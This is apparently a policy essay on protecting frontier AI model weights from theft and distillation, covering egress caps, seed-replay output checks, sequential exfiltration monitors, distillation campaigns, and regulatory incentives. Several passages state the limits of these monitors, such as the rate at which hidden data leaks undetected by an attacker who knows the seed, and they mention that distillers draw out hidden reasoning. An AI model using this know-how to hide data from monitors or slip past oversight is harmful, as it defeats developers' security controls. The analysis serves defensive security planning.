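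One remedy is to shrink the legitimate traffic. Text is easier to compress than weights, so a developer can compress the answers before they cross the capped connection and restore them exactly on the other side. In tests on real chatbot conversations, a language model reduced text to 18% of its original size, and versions specialised by subject reduced it to 9%. The cap could then be five to ten times tighter, which would delay theft of the weights by five to ten days.

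Asking the model for shorter answers could double that again for mathematics and programming. The most ambitious method in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* keeps the strong model behind the cap and lets it send out only yes-or-no replies to a weaker model's questions. Ten replies take up ten bits, and the post estimates that a cap based on this method could hold for 250 days. But on the harder tests, the weaker model corrected only 7% to 38% of the mistakes the method was meant to fix, so the method isn't ready for customers, who pay for the strong model's answers.

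Caps on outgoing data work best for a model that has no outside customers. If a company uses an unreleased model only for its own research, it could set the cap at a gigabyte a day, and a thief would need a thousand days to copy out a one-terabyte file. The weights of such models may also be the most worth stealing. Caps protect small files much less. Some companies take a published model and train a private add-on of perhaps 100 megabytes. If their staff normally send out a gigabyte a day, a thief could take the add-on in 2.4 hours at that rate.

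### Checking what the model sends out

A cap limits how much data leaves but doesn't detect stolen data hidden in answers to customers. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed, so a second run with the same model, question and seed should produce almost the same text. The developer records every question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample and compares the results. Hiding data in an answer requires changing some of its tokens, and those changes show up in the comparison.

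Running a model again with the same question and seed can produce different text, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same question and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the text had more than one continuation. With a Llama model on their own machines, only 0.2% did. A thief can still hide data within this variation, so their method reduces how much data can leak but doesn't stop the leak entirely.

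Rinberg and colleagues tested the checker on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts. On the largest, a thief who wanted to stay undetected could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry stolen data. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% limit is a worst case calculated from the tokens the checker would accept, and they expect real thieves to extract less.

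The share of innocent answers the checker would flag is less clear. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%), but the body gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The plots show the rate in per cent, so the lower figure is probably the intended one. Both figures are rates per token. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one wrongly flagged token in about 5% of 500-token answers, and a rate of 1% would do so in more than 99% of them.

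Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first token in the most suspicious category. This rule raised false alarms on at least 98% of simulated streams of 250 innocent answers and never detected one of the two kinds of attack they simulated.

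One monitoring method adds up evidence over many answers. A score starts at 1, rises when answers differ from the repeated run more often than normal rounding errors would explain, and falls when they don't. An alarm goes off if the score reaches 200. If later traffic resembles the innocent answers used to set up the monitor, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. A developer would have to set it up again after changing the model or the software that runs it, and perhaps when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

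The new monitor flagged none of the innocent streams. It caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. For attackers who knew the seed, results varied by model: the monitor always caught leaks of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B, but never caught even 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B within 250 answers.

A leak that slow may be tolerable for weights. At a terabyte of text a day and two bytes per token, 0.030 bits per token comes to about 1.9 gigabytes a day if every answer carries stolen data. A one-terabyte file would then take around 530 days to steal. With 23 times the traffic, it would take about 23 days, which is one reason to combine the checks with a cap. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such slow leaks could still expose small secrets, such as an encryption key.

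The checks should be fairly cheap. If 1% of answers contained stolen data, a random sample of 460 answers would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Checking an answer also takes perhaps a fifth to a third of the computing needed to write it, because the server can process the whole text at once. If Anthropic had checked 1% of its output in 2025, when it spent $2.7 billion on inference, the computing would have cost roughly $5 million to $9 million. This estimate excludes the cost of staff to investigate alarms and maintain the trusted server.

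The guarantee also depends on conditions that an intruder would try to break. The logs must be complete, the checking server must not be compromised, and nobody on the main servers can be able to influence the seeds or predict which answers will be sampled. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the weights can leave only through the answers, so backups, developers' machines and stolen hardware need separate protection.

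### What a delay of 200 days is worth

A thief who receives a model 200 days late has missed most of its commercial life. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model version loses 3.2 log points of market share a year, with a range of 2.4 to 3.6. At that rate, about 17% of its relative share remains after 200 days, with a range of 14% to 27%. The first-year loss of 2.56 log points mentioned earlier would leave about 25%.

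Delaying a theft lowers both the chance that it succeeds and the value of the stolen model, and these two effects multiply. With a 1% chance of detection each day, the thief has a 13% chance of finishing, by which time the model has 17% of its relative market share left. If the model's value to him is proportional to that share, his expected gain is about 2% of what an immediate theft would bring. With a 0.1% daily chance of detection, his expected gain is about 14% of that amount.

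A 200-day delay would use up most of the American lead of about eight months, so a state trying to catch up would have a stolen model better than its own for about 40 days. Open-weight models catch up in hacking ability about as quickly, so a criminal who waited 200 days could probably download a similar model.

Delaying theft does less to prevent lasting harm, such as help with biological weapons. It also does little against a thief who wants the newest model, unless the developer replaces each model before he can finish copying it. A partial copy is probably of little use once the developer has switched models, so slowing the copying is more effective when new models are released often.

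### Whether AI helps thieves more than guards

In *The Rhino's Horn*, Allen quotes the economist Yoram Barzel to explain why an asset doesn't automatically become more secure as it becomes more valuable. Owners can choose how to protect their property, but "thieves are also free to use whatever methods they see fit." AI gives both owners and thieves new methods.

*AI Security Priorities* predicts that AI will help attackers find flaws and carry out attacks on a larger scale. It also calls for defenders to use AI to audit systems and write safer code, and ranks research on safer code fifth in importance among its priorities. But it warns that AI-written code can also spread flaws faster. The agenda draws on a workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders, so it is evidence of informed opinion and doesn't measure attackers' or defenders' costs. Three of its authors also work for Irregular,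 a company that sells security assessments and could profit from the recommendations.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which needed no human hacker, is clearer evidence that attacks are getting cheaper. Running AI models is also getting cheaper, and published models soon match the best closed ones in hacking ability, so ordinary criminals may fairly soon be able to use methods that only well-funded groups can afford today.

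Cheaper theft could change which attackers a developer has to worry about. If AI made operations at RAND's SL4 ten times cheaper, a crime syndicate could afford one, though it would still lack an intelligence service's agents and equipment. The most capable states might gain less from AI because they already have the people to carry out these operations.

Defenders also have advantages. A developer can examine its own code, which outsiders often can't see, and each repair closes a flaw to every attacker at once. It can also use its newest model for this work before anyone else has access to it. That puts it in a better position than a hospital or a small software company. *AI Security Priorities* points out, however, that cost, limited staff and the difficulty of fitting a repair into existing systems can delay or prevent its use. A developer also depends on suppliers and cloud companies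 that may be slower to make repairs.

Much of the cost of strong security goes on things other than software, such as windowless buildings, guards and specially designed chips, which AI does not make much cheaper. Suppose these account for half the price of protection and AI makes the other half free. In the extended model, this price, m, then falls from 0.02 to 0.01. If AI also makes theft four times easier, the chance of theft still rises from 20% to 28%, so even an extreme improvement in defensive software would not offset the easier theft.

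The available evidence suggests that AI is making break-ins cheaper, but it doesn't establish that attackers are gaining overall. No public measurement compares attackers' and defenders' costs for the same target. A developer can prepare for either outcome by favouring measures that also work against a cleverer intruder. A physical cap on outgoing data is the clearest example, because an AI system that finds a flaw in minutes still can't send a terabyte through a connection that carries a gigabyte a day. AI also changes less about human weaknesses, which led to the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

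### The precedent of copy protection

From the late 1990s, file-sharing services such as Napster let anyone share copies of songs almost for free. Music companies responded with lawsuits and encryption, but by 2009 even Apple's download store had dropped copy protection for music. Streaming services later brought many listeners back by making it easier to pay for access than to look for free copies. Software companies also shifted from selling programs on discs towards offering subscriptions and running programs on their own servers.

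The film industry's experience with DVDs shows why individual copies were so hard to protect. DVDs had a lock that tied each disc to one region of the world, a signal that prevented copying onto videotape, and encryption that only a player with the right key could undo. Allen writes that people broke all three rather quickly, and that others could then download a ready-made way round them. Once one skilled person had broken the protection, everyone else could copy almost for free. In the extended model, this means that *a* collapsed for the whole public at once.

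Frontier developers started out selling access instead of copies, which these industries only did later. A record company selling discs had to give the music to millions of people, any of whom could copy it. A developer that sells access through an API gives customers only the model's answers, although they can try to use those to imitate the model. Weights are also far larger than songs and need expensive chips to run, so few people could use a stolen frontier model at home. A model version also loses most of its market within a year, whereas an old song may sell for decades.

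Thieves' motives differ as well. People who copied music usually shared it, so a single leak could reach everyone. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, in which case the developer's customers can't switch to a free copy and the developer might never learn of the theft. But if a thief publishes the weights, they become as easy to copy as music.

Legal pressure works better on some thieves than others. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of protecting the weights themselves and found forensic watermarks the most promising. These hidden marks let an owner recognise its model after a theft, and they are cheap to add and reasonably hard to remove. They could help a developer sue a company that sells a stolen model under another name, but would do little against an intelligence agency that uses the model in secret.

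A developer that installs weights on a customer's premises loses much of its advantage over the record companies, because the customer then has both the protected file and the machine that unlocks it, as the owner of a DVD player did. Confidential computing would have to withstand someone who can take the hardware apart and work on it for months.

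## Copying a model without taking its weights

Someone who can't get a model's weights can still train another model on its answers, learn how its developer built it, or wait until somebody publishes a model that is nearly as good. Each of these options limits what a developer gains by protecting the weights.

### The thief's cheapest alternative

Making a file harder to steal affects a thief only until another method suits him better. Any protection beyond that point is wasted on him. Suppose that stealing the weights costs 100, while distillation costs 20 and gives him a copy with 80% of the value. If the full model is worth V to him, theft leaves him with V − 100 and distillation with 0.8V − 20. He prefers theft if

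V − 100 > 0.8V − 20

which holds when V is above 400.

| Value of the full model to the thief | Cost of theft | Left after theft | Left after distillation | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 220 | Distillation |
| 300 | 500 | −200 | 220 | Distillation |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 780 | Theft |
| 1,000 | 220 | 780 | 780 | Either |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 780 | Distillation |

A thief switches from stealing the weights to distilling the model when theft costs more than 20 + 0.2V, where V is the model's value to him, 20 is the price of the distilled substitute, and 0.2V is the value the substitute lacks. If he values the model at 300, he switches at 80, so raising the cost of theft from 100 to 500 doesn't change his choice. If he values it at 1,000, he steals it until theft costs 220, and raising the cost further has no effect.

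Preventing theft saves the developer less if the thief distills the model instead. If a stolen copy would cost the developer 1,000 and a distilled copy 800, the switch saves only 200, so a measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth 20, not 100. The saving can be much larger if the harm comes from an ability that the distilled copy lacks. For example, a model that refuses questions about weapons gives an imitator no answers to train on, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

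Raising the cost of distillation can also make theft more attractive. If the developer raises it from 20 to 60, the thief who values the model at 300 gains 180 from distilling it, down from 220. He would gain 200 from stealing it, so he now steals it instead. Lohn (2026) made a similar point in testimony to a US congressional commission on China. He thought China had little reason to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing as models became useful for hacking. Anthropic's Mythos gave China a further motive because outsiders couldn't try the model.

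### How distillation works

An imitator starts with his own model, which can be a free open-weight one, and a large set of questions covering the abilities he wants to copy. He sends the questions to the stronger model (the teacher), saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. Bad answers are easy to identify in programming, because he can run the code and see whether it works.

He then trains his own model (the student) to produce the remaining answers. At each token, the student gives some probability q to the token that the teacher wrote, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average of

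−log q

This penalty is about 2.3 if q is 10% and about 0.1 if q is 90%. He then tests the student and collects more answers on the subjects where it still fails.

Developers also distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). They can train on the probabilities the teacher model assigned to every possible token, which contain more information than the single token a customer sees.

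A model trained on another model's answers learns more if they include the reasoning behind them. Distillers mainly want this chain of thought, according to *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of it, but some distillers have found ways to get its models to reveal the original.

A student model learns little about subjects the imitator never asked about, and it doesn't acquire the teacher model's weights or architecture. It may learn the form of good answers without the skill to handle new problems. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an imitator can leave refusals out of the training data.

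The copier also has to start again whenever the teacher model improves. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". That would be true only of a company that did nothing but distil. A student model can then train on problems with checkable answers, and may eventually outperform its teacher on them.

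### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, it wrote to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee about Alibaba. According to a news report carried by Euronext (2026), operators linked to Alibaba generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says their questions concentrated on software engineering and "agentic reasoning", in which a model works through a task in many steps. Anthropic told the senators that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sooner.

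The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) followed on 8 September with a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers, and spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' strategy and say it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost.

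Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say DeepSeek's campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025 and helped to train R1, which came out in early 2025. But their list of the models DeepSeek used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used those for later versions of its models, but not for the original R1. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download. The central charge matches what Anthropic had reported, and these problems don't disprove it, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which company copied which model.

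DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Alibaba also had not answered questions from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times about Anthropic's June letter when Chen and Zhang published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

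China's foreign ministry called the agencies' claims unfounded, and its commerce ministry said they had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The American side also accepts that the technique is legitimate in general, but objects to the fraudulent accounts, the breach of the developers' terms and the scale. The commerce ministry's reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

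### Questions asked and ability gained

According to Сизов, Anthropic had counted almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns by September, and linked 151 million of them, made between May and July, to Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding the two Alibaba figures could count some exchanges twice.

These numbers measure use of Claude and are a poor guide to how much another model improved. Google reported a campaign of only 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to the security publication Lawfare, but that many well-chosen questions may improve a student model more than millions of repetitive ones. Some of the Claude traffic may also have had other purposes, since the agencies say that MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool for everyday software work. The agencies give no figures for the money or time that distillation saved. EconoTimes' *U.S.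 Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither they nor Anthropic quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

Buying a model's answers costs far less than developing a leading model. The 28.8 million answers in the June letter would have cost about $1.4 million, assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per answer and a price of $25 per million tokens. A leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

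Training the student model still takes chips, engineers and a good base model. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only the computing for one final run. The agencies object that it leaves out the cost of distilled data, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. They cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Distillation may therefore let a company with a large research programme catch up cheaply, but it doesn't make a frontier model cheap for everyone.

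### What it costs to stop distillation

The agencies recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with other companies, and subtly worsen the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use everything their subscription allows, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate.

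A careful distiller can avoid these signs by spreading requests across many accounts and days. In the June case, 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days and 25,000 accounts averaged about 26 a day per account, which is no more than a busy programmer might need. A usage limit low enough to stop that would also stop many ordinary customers. Identity checks are more promising because they make each false account more expensive, but they also deter honest customers who dislike sending a passport to an AI company and exclude those who don't have the right documents.

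Even an accurate detector can block many honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will catch 22,500 distillers and flag 99,750 honest customers. If those customers each pay $20 a month and all leave, the developer loses about $24 million a year in revenue. Staff can review each case before blocking the account, but that also costs money and takes time.

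A provider that gives suspected copiers subtly worse answers avoids the complaints that blocking their accounts would produce, but customers flagged by mistake may not notice that they are getting bad code or bad advice. Hiding the model's reasoning from every customer deprives copiers of some of the best training material, but it also makes it harder for customers to see where an answer went wrong. Brundage thought it would be hard to defend against distillation at all without making the product less useful.

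Blocked distillers can also come back. The agencies say that the distillers' systems switch automatically to another route when one closes. If a replacement account costs $100, shutting down all 25,000 accounts once adds $2.5 million to the cost of the campaign. The total is then nearly three times the assumed bill for answers, but still tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

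The law offers limited protection against this kind of copying. American export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan to combat distillation would deter Chinese companies.

Protecting weights from theft is easier in several respects than preventing distillation. Few people need the weights, so restricting access mostly inconveniences the developer's own staff, whereas measures against distillation inconvenience its customers. An egress limit can delay a theft of weights by months, but it does almost nothing against distillation. At two bytes per token, the answers in the June case would amount to about 2.6 gigabytes a day, or roughly a quarter of one per cent of a terabyte of daily traffic. Confidential computing doesn't help either, because the distiller collects only answers that the developer has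 agreed to sell.

A developer can stop outside distillation completely by keeping the model to itself. But it then loses the revenue from selling access, and anyone who badly wants the model has more reason to steal the weights.

### Know-how as another way in

A rival can also steal the methods a developer used to build its model. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that more efficient algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that learned a year's worth of a developer's improvements could train an equivalent model with about a third of the computing power.

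RAND published its study of these "algorithmic insights", which cover methods for training a model, improving it afterwards and running it more efficiently, in July 2026. The study draws on a literature search and a workshop with 20 experts. It identifies 44 attack vectors in nine categories, compared with 38 vectors in RAND's earlier study of weights.

It also defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five classes of attacker. ISL1 and ISL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice. At ISL3, a company formally classifies its secrets, separates its networks and watches for disloyal staff. The top two levels may require isolated buildings, shielding against electronic eavesdropping, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. A company could aim for SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its methods. The researchers don't estimate what the theft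 of any particular method would cost, so a company can't work out from the levels how much to spend.

Methods are harder to contain than weights mainly because so many people need to know them. Engineers have to discuss a new technique to use it. Suppose each person who knows it has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 2% if 20 people know it and about 39% if 500 do. The experts at the workshop rated spying through human contacts and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible even for the least capable class of attacker.

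Ideas are also hard to protect because they can be short. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is one of the field's most important ideas, yet someone could explain it over the phone. Outsiders can learn some ideas from the finished product. For example, once they saw models that reason at length before answering, they knew that the approach worked.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. This makes it harder for researchers to help each other, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect it to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does. But the benefit could last longer. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. A rival who stole the technique before it was published could have used it to improve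 every model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a working model.

### How far behind the open models are

A thief without engineers can wait for a good enough open-weight model to be released for free. Epoch AI estimates that it would take six to seven months for one to match the hacking ability of today's best closed models. The estimated American lead over China is slightly longer, at seven to eight months, and Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models.

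The true gap could be larger or smaller for a particular use. These estimates can't fully account for models that American developers haven't released, and a model trained on a rival's answers to test-like questions may do better on tests than in real work. But customers seem to accept the substitutes. ABC News reports that Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are becoming more popular in the United States, where some people see them as cheaper and more efficient.

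A short gap between closed and open-weight models limits what a closed model's developer can charge, even while its model is the best. Suppose a job is worth $10 to a customer if the closed model does it and $8 if an open-weight model does, and running the open-weight model costs $1. The open-weight model leaves the customer $7 better off, so he will pay at most $3 for the closed one. If the open-weight model were further behind and its work were worth only $4, he would pay up to $7.

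The gap also limits how long secrecy protects revenue. The median frontier version on OpenRouter initially loses half of its share of revenue every twelve weeks. If a version kept losing share at that rate and the market stayed the same size, it would earn about 82% of its lifetime revenue in its first seven months. A theft in the first week could therefore do serious commercial damage, while a theft after seven months would threaten less than a fifth of the revenue, and customers might have a free alternative by then.

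It isn't clear how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Chinese developers also do their own research and learn from published work. If distillation explains much of it, stopping distillation would lengthen the gap and make the weights more valuable to their owner and to a thief.

### Is it futile to guard weights?

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Alec Muffett, who has worked in computing since 1985, says he thinks protecting weights will become less important as models improve, whereas RAND claims it will become more important. He compares weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system owned by the telephone company AT&T. Universities got the code under strict legal conditions, but people largely ignored them and passed copies from hand to hand for about twenty years. Then the free system Linux became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions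 of Unix died out or survived in niches. Muffett sees the same pattern in attempts to control encryption and to stop people copying music and films.

Muffett doesn't object to RAND's security advice itself, and says he would treat a company's staff database in much the same way. But he argues that the advice can't preserve a technological lead. Less than two years after the first big leak of a company's private AI model, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. He believes the winners will be those who publish widely and innovate faster than everyone else.

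The Unix story supports his point about substitutes more than his point about theft. Linux's programmers wrote a new system instead of using AT&T's code, so perfect secrecy wouldn't have stopped them. But they needed little more than their own time and ordinary computers. A developer who wants to give away a rival to a frontier model first needs a great deal of money, and may stop publishing when it no longer suits them, as Meta did with its best model in 2026. The 671-billion-weight models also spread because their developer chose to publish them. They are evidence that older abilities quickly become cheap, but little evidence of whether a criminal could get the newest ones.

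In early 2025, Brundage thought people sometimes exaggerated what distillation could do. He hadn't seen proof that DeepSeek had partly distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, and even if it had, R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests. He expected that an imitator would sometimes need the real weights, perhaps because the base model mattered a great deal. He also expected some future models to cost billions of dollars to train, and others to learn from very sensitive data or do very sensitive work. He argued that developers should build the means to protect weights even if many models turn out not to need that protection.

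The two positions are partly compatible. Muffett's argument works well for an ordinary commercial model that is more than about six months old, and Brundage's works well for a few models that are new, unusually dangerous or closed to outsiders. Muffett and Brundage disagree about whether imitators can match those few models before having one stops being an advantage.

Researchers could settle part of this by training two copies of the same base model, one on a frontier model's answers and the other on material from elsewhere, using the same amount of computing for each. They could then compare both copies with the frontier model on new problems, and repeat the test with ten and a hundred times as many answers. If the distilled copy stopped improving well short of the frontier model, the weights would still have value that people couldn't get just by questioning the model. If it nearly caught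 up, including in the abilities that worry governments most, Muffett's case would be much stronger.

Mythos offers a rougher test of how much access to a model's answers helps rivals, since Anthropic at first kept it from the general public. If open-weight models take much longer to match Mythos than they took to match publicly available models, that access probably matters a great deal, and keeping a model private delays rivals meaningfully. If they catch up just as quickly, rivals are relying on their own research or published ideas, and a developer gains less by guarding either the model's answers or its weights.

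The behaviour of intelligence services would also be informative. If a state can distil a model for a few million dollars but still spends far more trying to steal its weights, it evidently doesn't regard a distilled copy as equivalent to the original.

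## Private incentives and harm to others

A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security if a theft would also hurt other people. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

In the Gordon–Loeb example, a theft would cost the developer $1 billion, and the developer's best security budget is about $43 million. Suppose the theft would also cost outsiders $9 billion, perhaps because criminals use the model to break into banks and hospitals. The developer's best budget for protecting its own interests would stay the same, but the total damage would be $10 billion, which justifies a budget of $180 million.

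| Security budget | Chance of theft | Developer's budget plus its own expected loss | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $43 million | 6.3% | $106 million | $569 million |
| $180 million | 2% | $200 million | $180 million |

The larger budget leaves the developer $94 million worse off and saves outsiders $389 million. The developer has a sound financial reason to stop spending at $43 million, because the next dollar would save it only about a dollar, even though it would also save outsiders nine dollars.

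The gap between the developer's best budget and society's is widest for an old model that earns little. If a theft would cost the developer only $100 million but cost outsiders $9.9 billion, the developer's best budget is zero, while the best budget for society is still $180 million.

A developer's loss can also exceed society's. When a thief takes customers from a developer, much of the developer's loss is somebody else's gain. If $600 million of the $1,000 million is profit that moves to another company, and nobody else is harmed, society loses only $400 million and the best budget falls to $20 million. Developers may therefore spend too much on protecting sales and too little on preventing harm to others, although thefts that discourage investment in the next model also harm society.

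### When rivals hold each other back

Nevo gives two reasons why the market won't produce enough security. The first is that poor security can harm others without hurting the company. For example, a foreign state could plant a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a future war, which wouldn't affect the company's profits in peacetime. The second is that a company that invests heavily in security when its rivals don't will fall behind them.

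Suppose two rival companies would each spend $100 million a year on strong security and avoid $200 million in expected losses. If only one adopts it, that company releases its models later and loses $300 million of profit to the other. The table shows one company's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with neither company having strong security.

| | Rival has strong security | Rival has weak security |
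|---|---|---|
| Company has strong security | +100 | −200 |
| Company has weak security | +300 | 0 |

Each of two rival companies earns more with weak security, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it, although they would both be better off if both had strong security. An enforceable agreement between them would solve this problem but not the externality, because the companies would still have no reason to count outsiders' losses when negotiating a joint standard.

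Google DeepMind (2025) made a related argument, calling security a "collective-action problem". According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole frontier field applies them.

Those recommendations have risen since mid-2025. For models that greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or manipulation, Google now recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. Google accepts that powerful states might want a model good at hacking, but it expects society's defences to adapt and thinks that higher security would sacrifice too much innovation. In making this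 judgement, Google, a private company, is weighing the burden on itself against harm to the public.

How much one developer's security helps depends on how similar the leading models are. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights. The chance of at least one theft is 27%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 20%, and if thieves switch to the other two developers, it may hardly fall. If all three cut their risk to 1%, it falls to 3%. But if one developer has a model that nobody else can match, whether that model gets out depends only on that developer's security. Google's argument is therefore weakest for the most advanced model, which is also the one most worth stealing.

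Google's framework also allows weaker security than it recommends, as long as similar models elsewhere are no better protected. This is reasonable for one company, because securing one of several equivalent models achieves little. But if every developer followed the same rule, each could justify weak security by citing the others, and none would have to improve.

Anthropic tries to avoid this problem with a conditional promise. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protection, and will delay its own development if necessary. Such promises can support cooperation because no developer has to act first and risk acting alone. But a single careless competitor would release Anthropic from its promise, and strong evidence about every competitor will be hard to get because developers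 don't publish the security levels they have reached. Zvi objects that if Anthropic's recommendations for the industry describe what safety requires, then by its own account Anthropic's measures are insufficient whenever they fall short of those recommendations.

### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemicals and hospitals

Other industries have faced the same problem. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) compared American security rules in several of these industries and drew on interviews with experts in government, AI and cybersecurity. It found that rules work by making security more rewarding or neglect more expensive. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what the study's cases imply for model weights.

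| Industry | What changed firms' calculations | Costs and failures | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A plant cannot operate without a licence, which the regulator can suspend | Continual reporting and inspections | The power to halt operations can matter more than fines, but AI developers have no licence to lose |
| Chemicals | Facilities with enough dangerous material had to meet 18 security goals in their own way | Each site had to write a security plan; officials left the cybersecurity guidance unrevised for over ten years | Flexible goals suit a changing technology if somebody keeps them current |
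| Health care | Fines, occasional prison sentences and a public list of large data breaches | Small providers struggled to assess their risks; at one point 60 investigators covered over a million organisations | With few frontier developers, a regulator could inspect each one |
| Electricity | Voluntary industry rules became compulsory after major blackouts | Some firms had not fully followed the voluntary rules | One weak firm can endanger everyone |
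| Defence contracting | Firms that fail to comply can lose government work | Some small firms stayed away | Rewards reach only companies that want them |

The chemical rules addressed a clear externality, since more than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk site. But such mandates can lapse. The legal authority for these rules expired in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them.

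The most useful finding for AI is that audits can reveal security gaps that self-assessment misses. American health officials at first relied mainly on organisations' self-assessments. When they began auditing a sample, they found that many of the organisations lacked basic protection for patients' records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, until audits in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor login. AI developers have also mostly described their own security so far.

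Mitch and colleagues could not determine which rules produced the best security, because few firms publish security data. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their evidence is more useful for understanding how rules fail than for estimating how many thefts the rules prevent.

Four approaches have been proposed for getting AI developers to secure their model weights. A legal mandate could set the strictest requirements and cover every high-risk developer, but it would burden them most. Making security a condition of selling to the government would affect only companies that want those sales. An industry certificate would draw on developers' expertise, though its standards would probably be weaker. The lightest approach is voluntary cooperation, in which officials share intelligence, test developers' defences and help vet staff.

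Mitch and colleagues sketch a mandate with fines of $500,000 to $10 million for significant violations. In the example above, a developer is $94 million better off spending $43 million instead of $180 million, so it could pay such a fine and still come out ahead. For critical violations, fines start at $10 million and grow by perhaps $5 million a day, which would wipe out the gain after about 17 days. But they also suggest capping the total, for instance at 2% of annual revenue. With that cap, a developer earning less than about $4.7 billion a year would still gain by breaking the rule, even if it was certain to be caught. The regulator's power to suspend training or deployment may therefore matter more than its fines.

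### Mandates, liability, subsidies and research

The same example makes it possible to compare policies. The figures assume that officials know how well security spending works, which they don't.

| Policy | Security budget | Chance of theft | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43 million | 6.3% | Developer |
| Mandate at the right level | $180 million | 2% | Developer |
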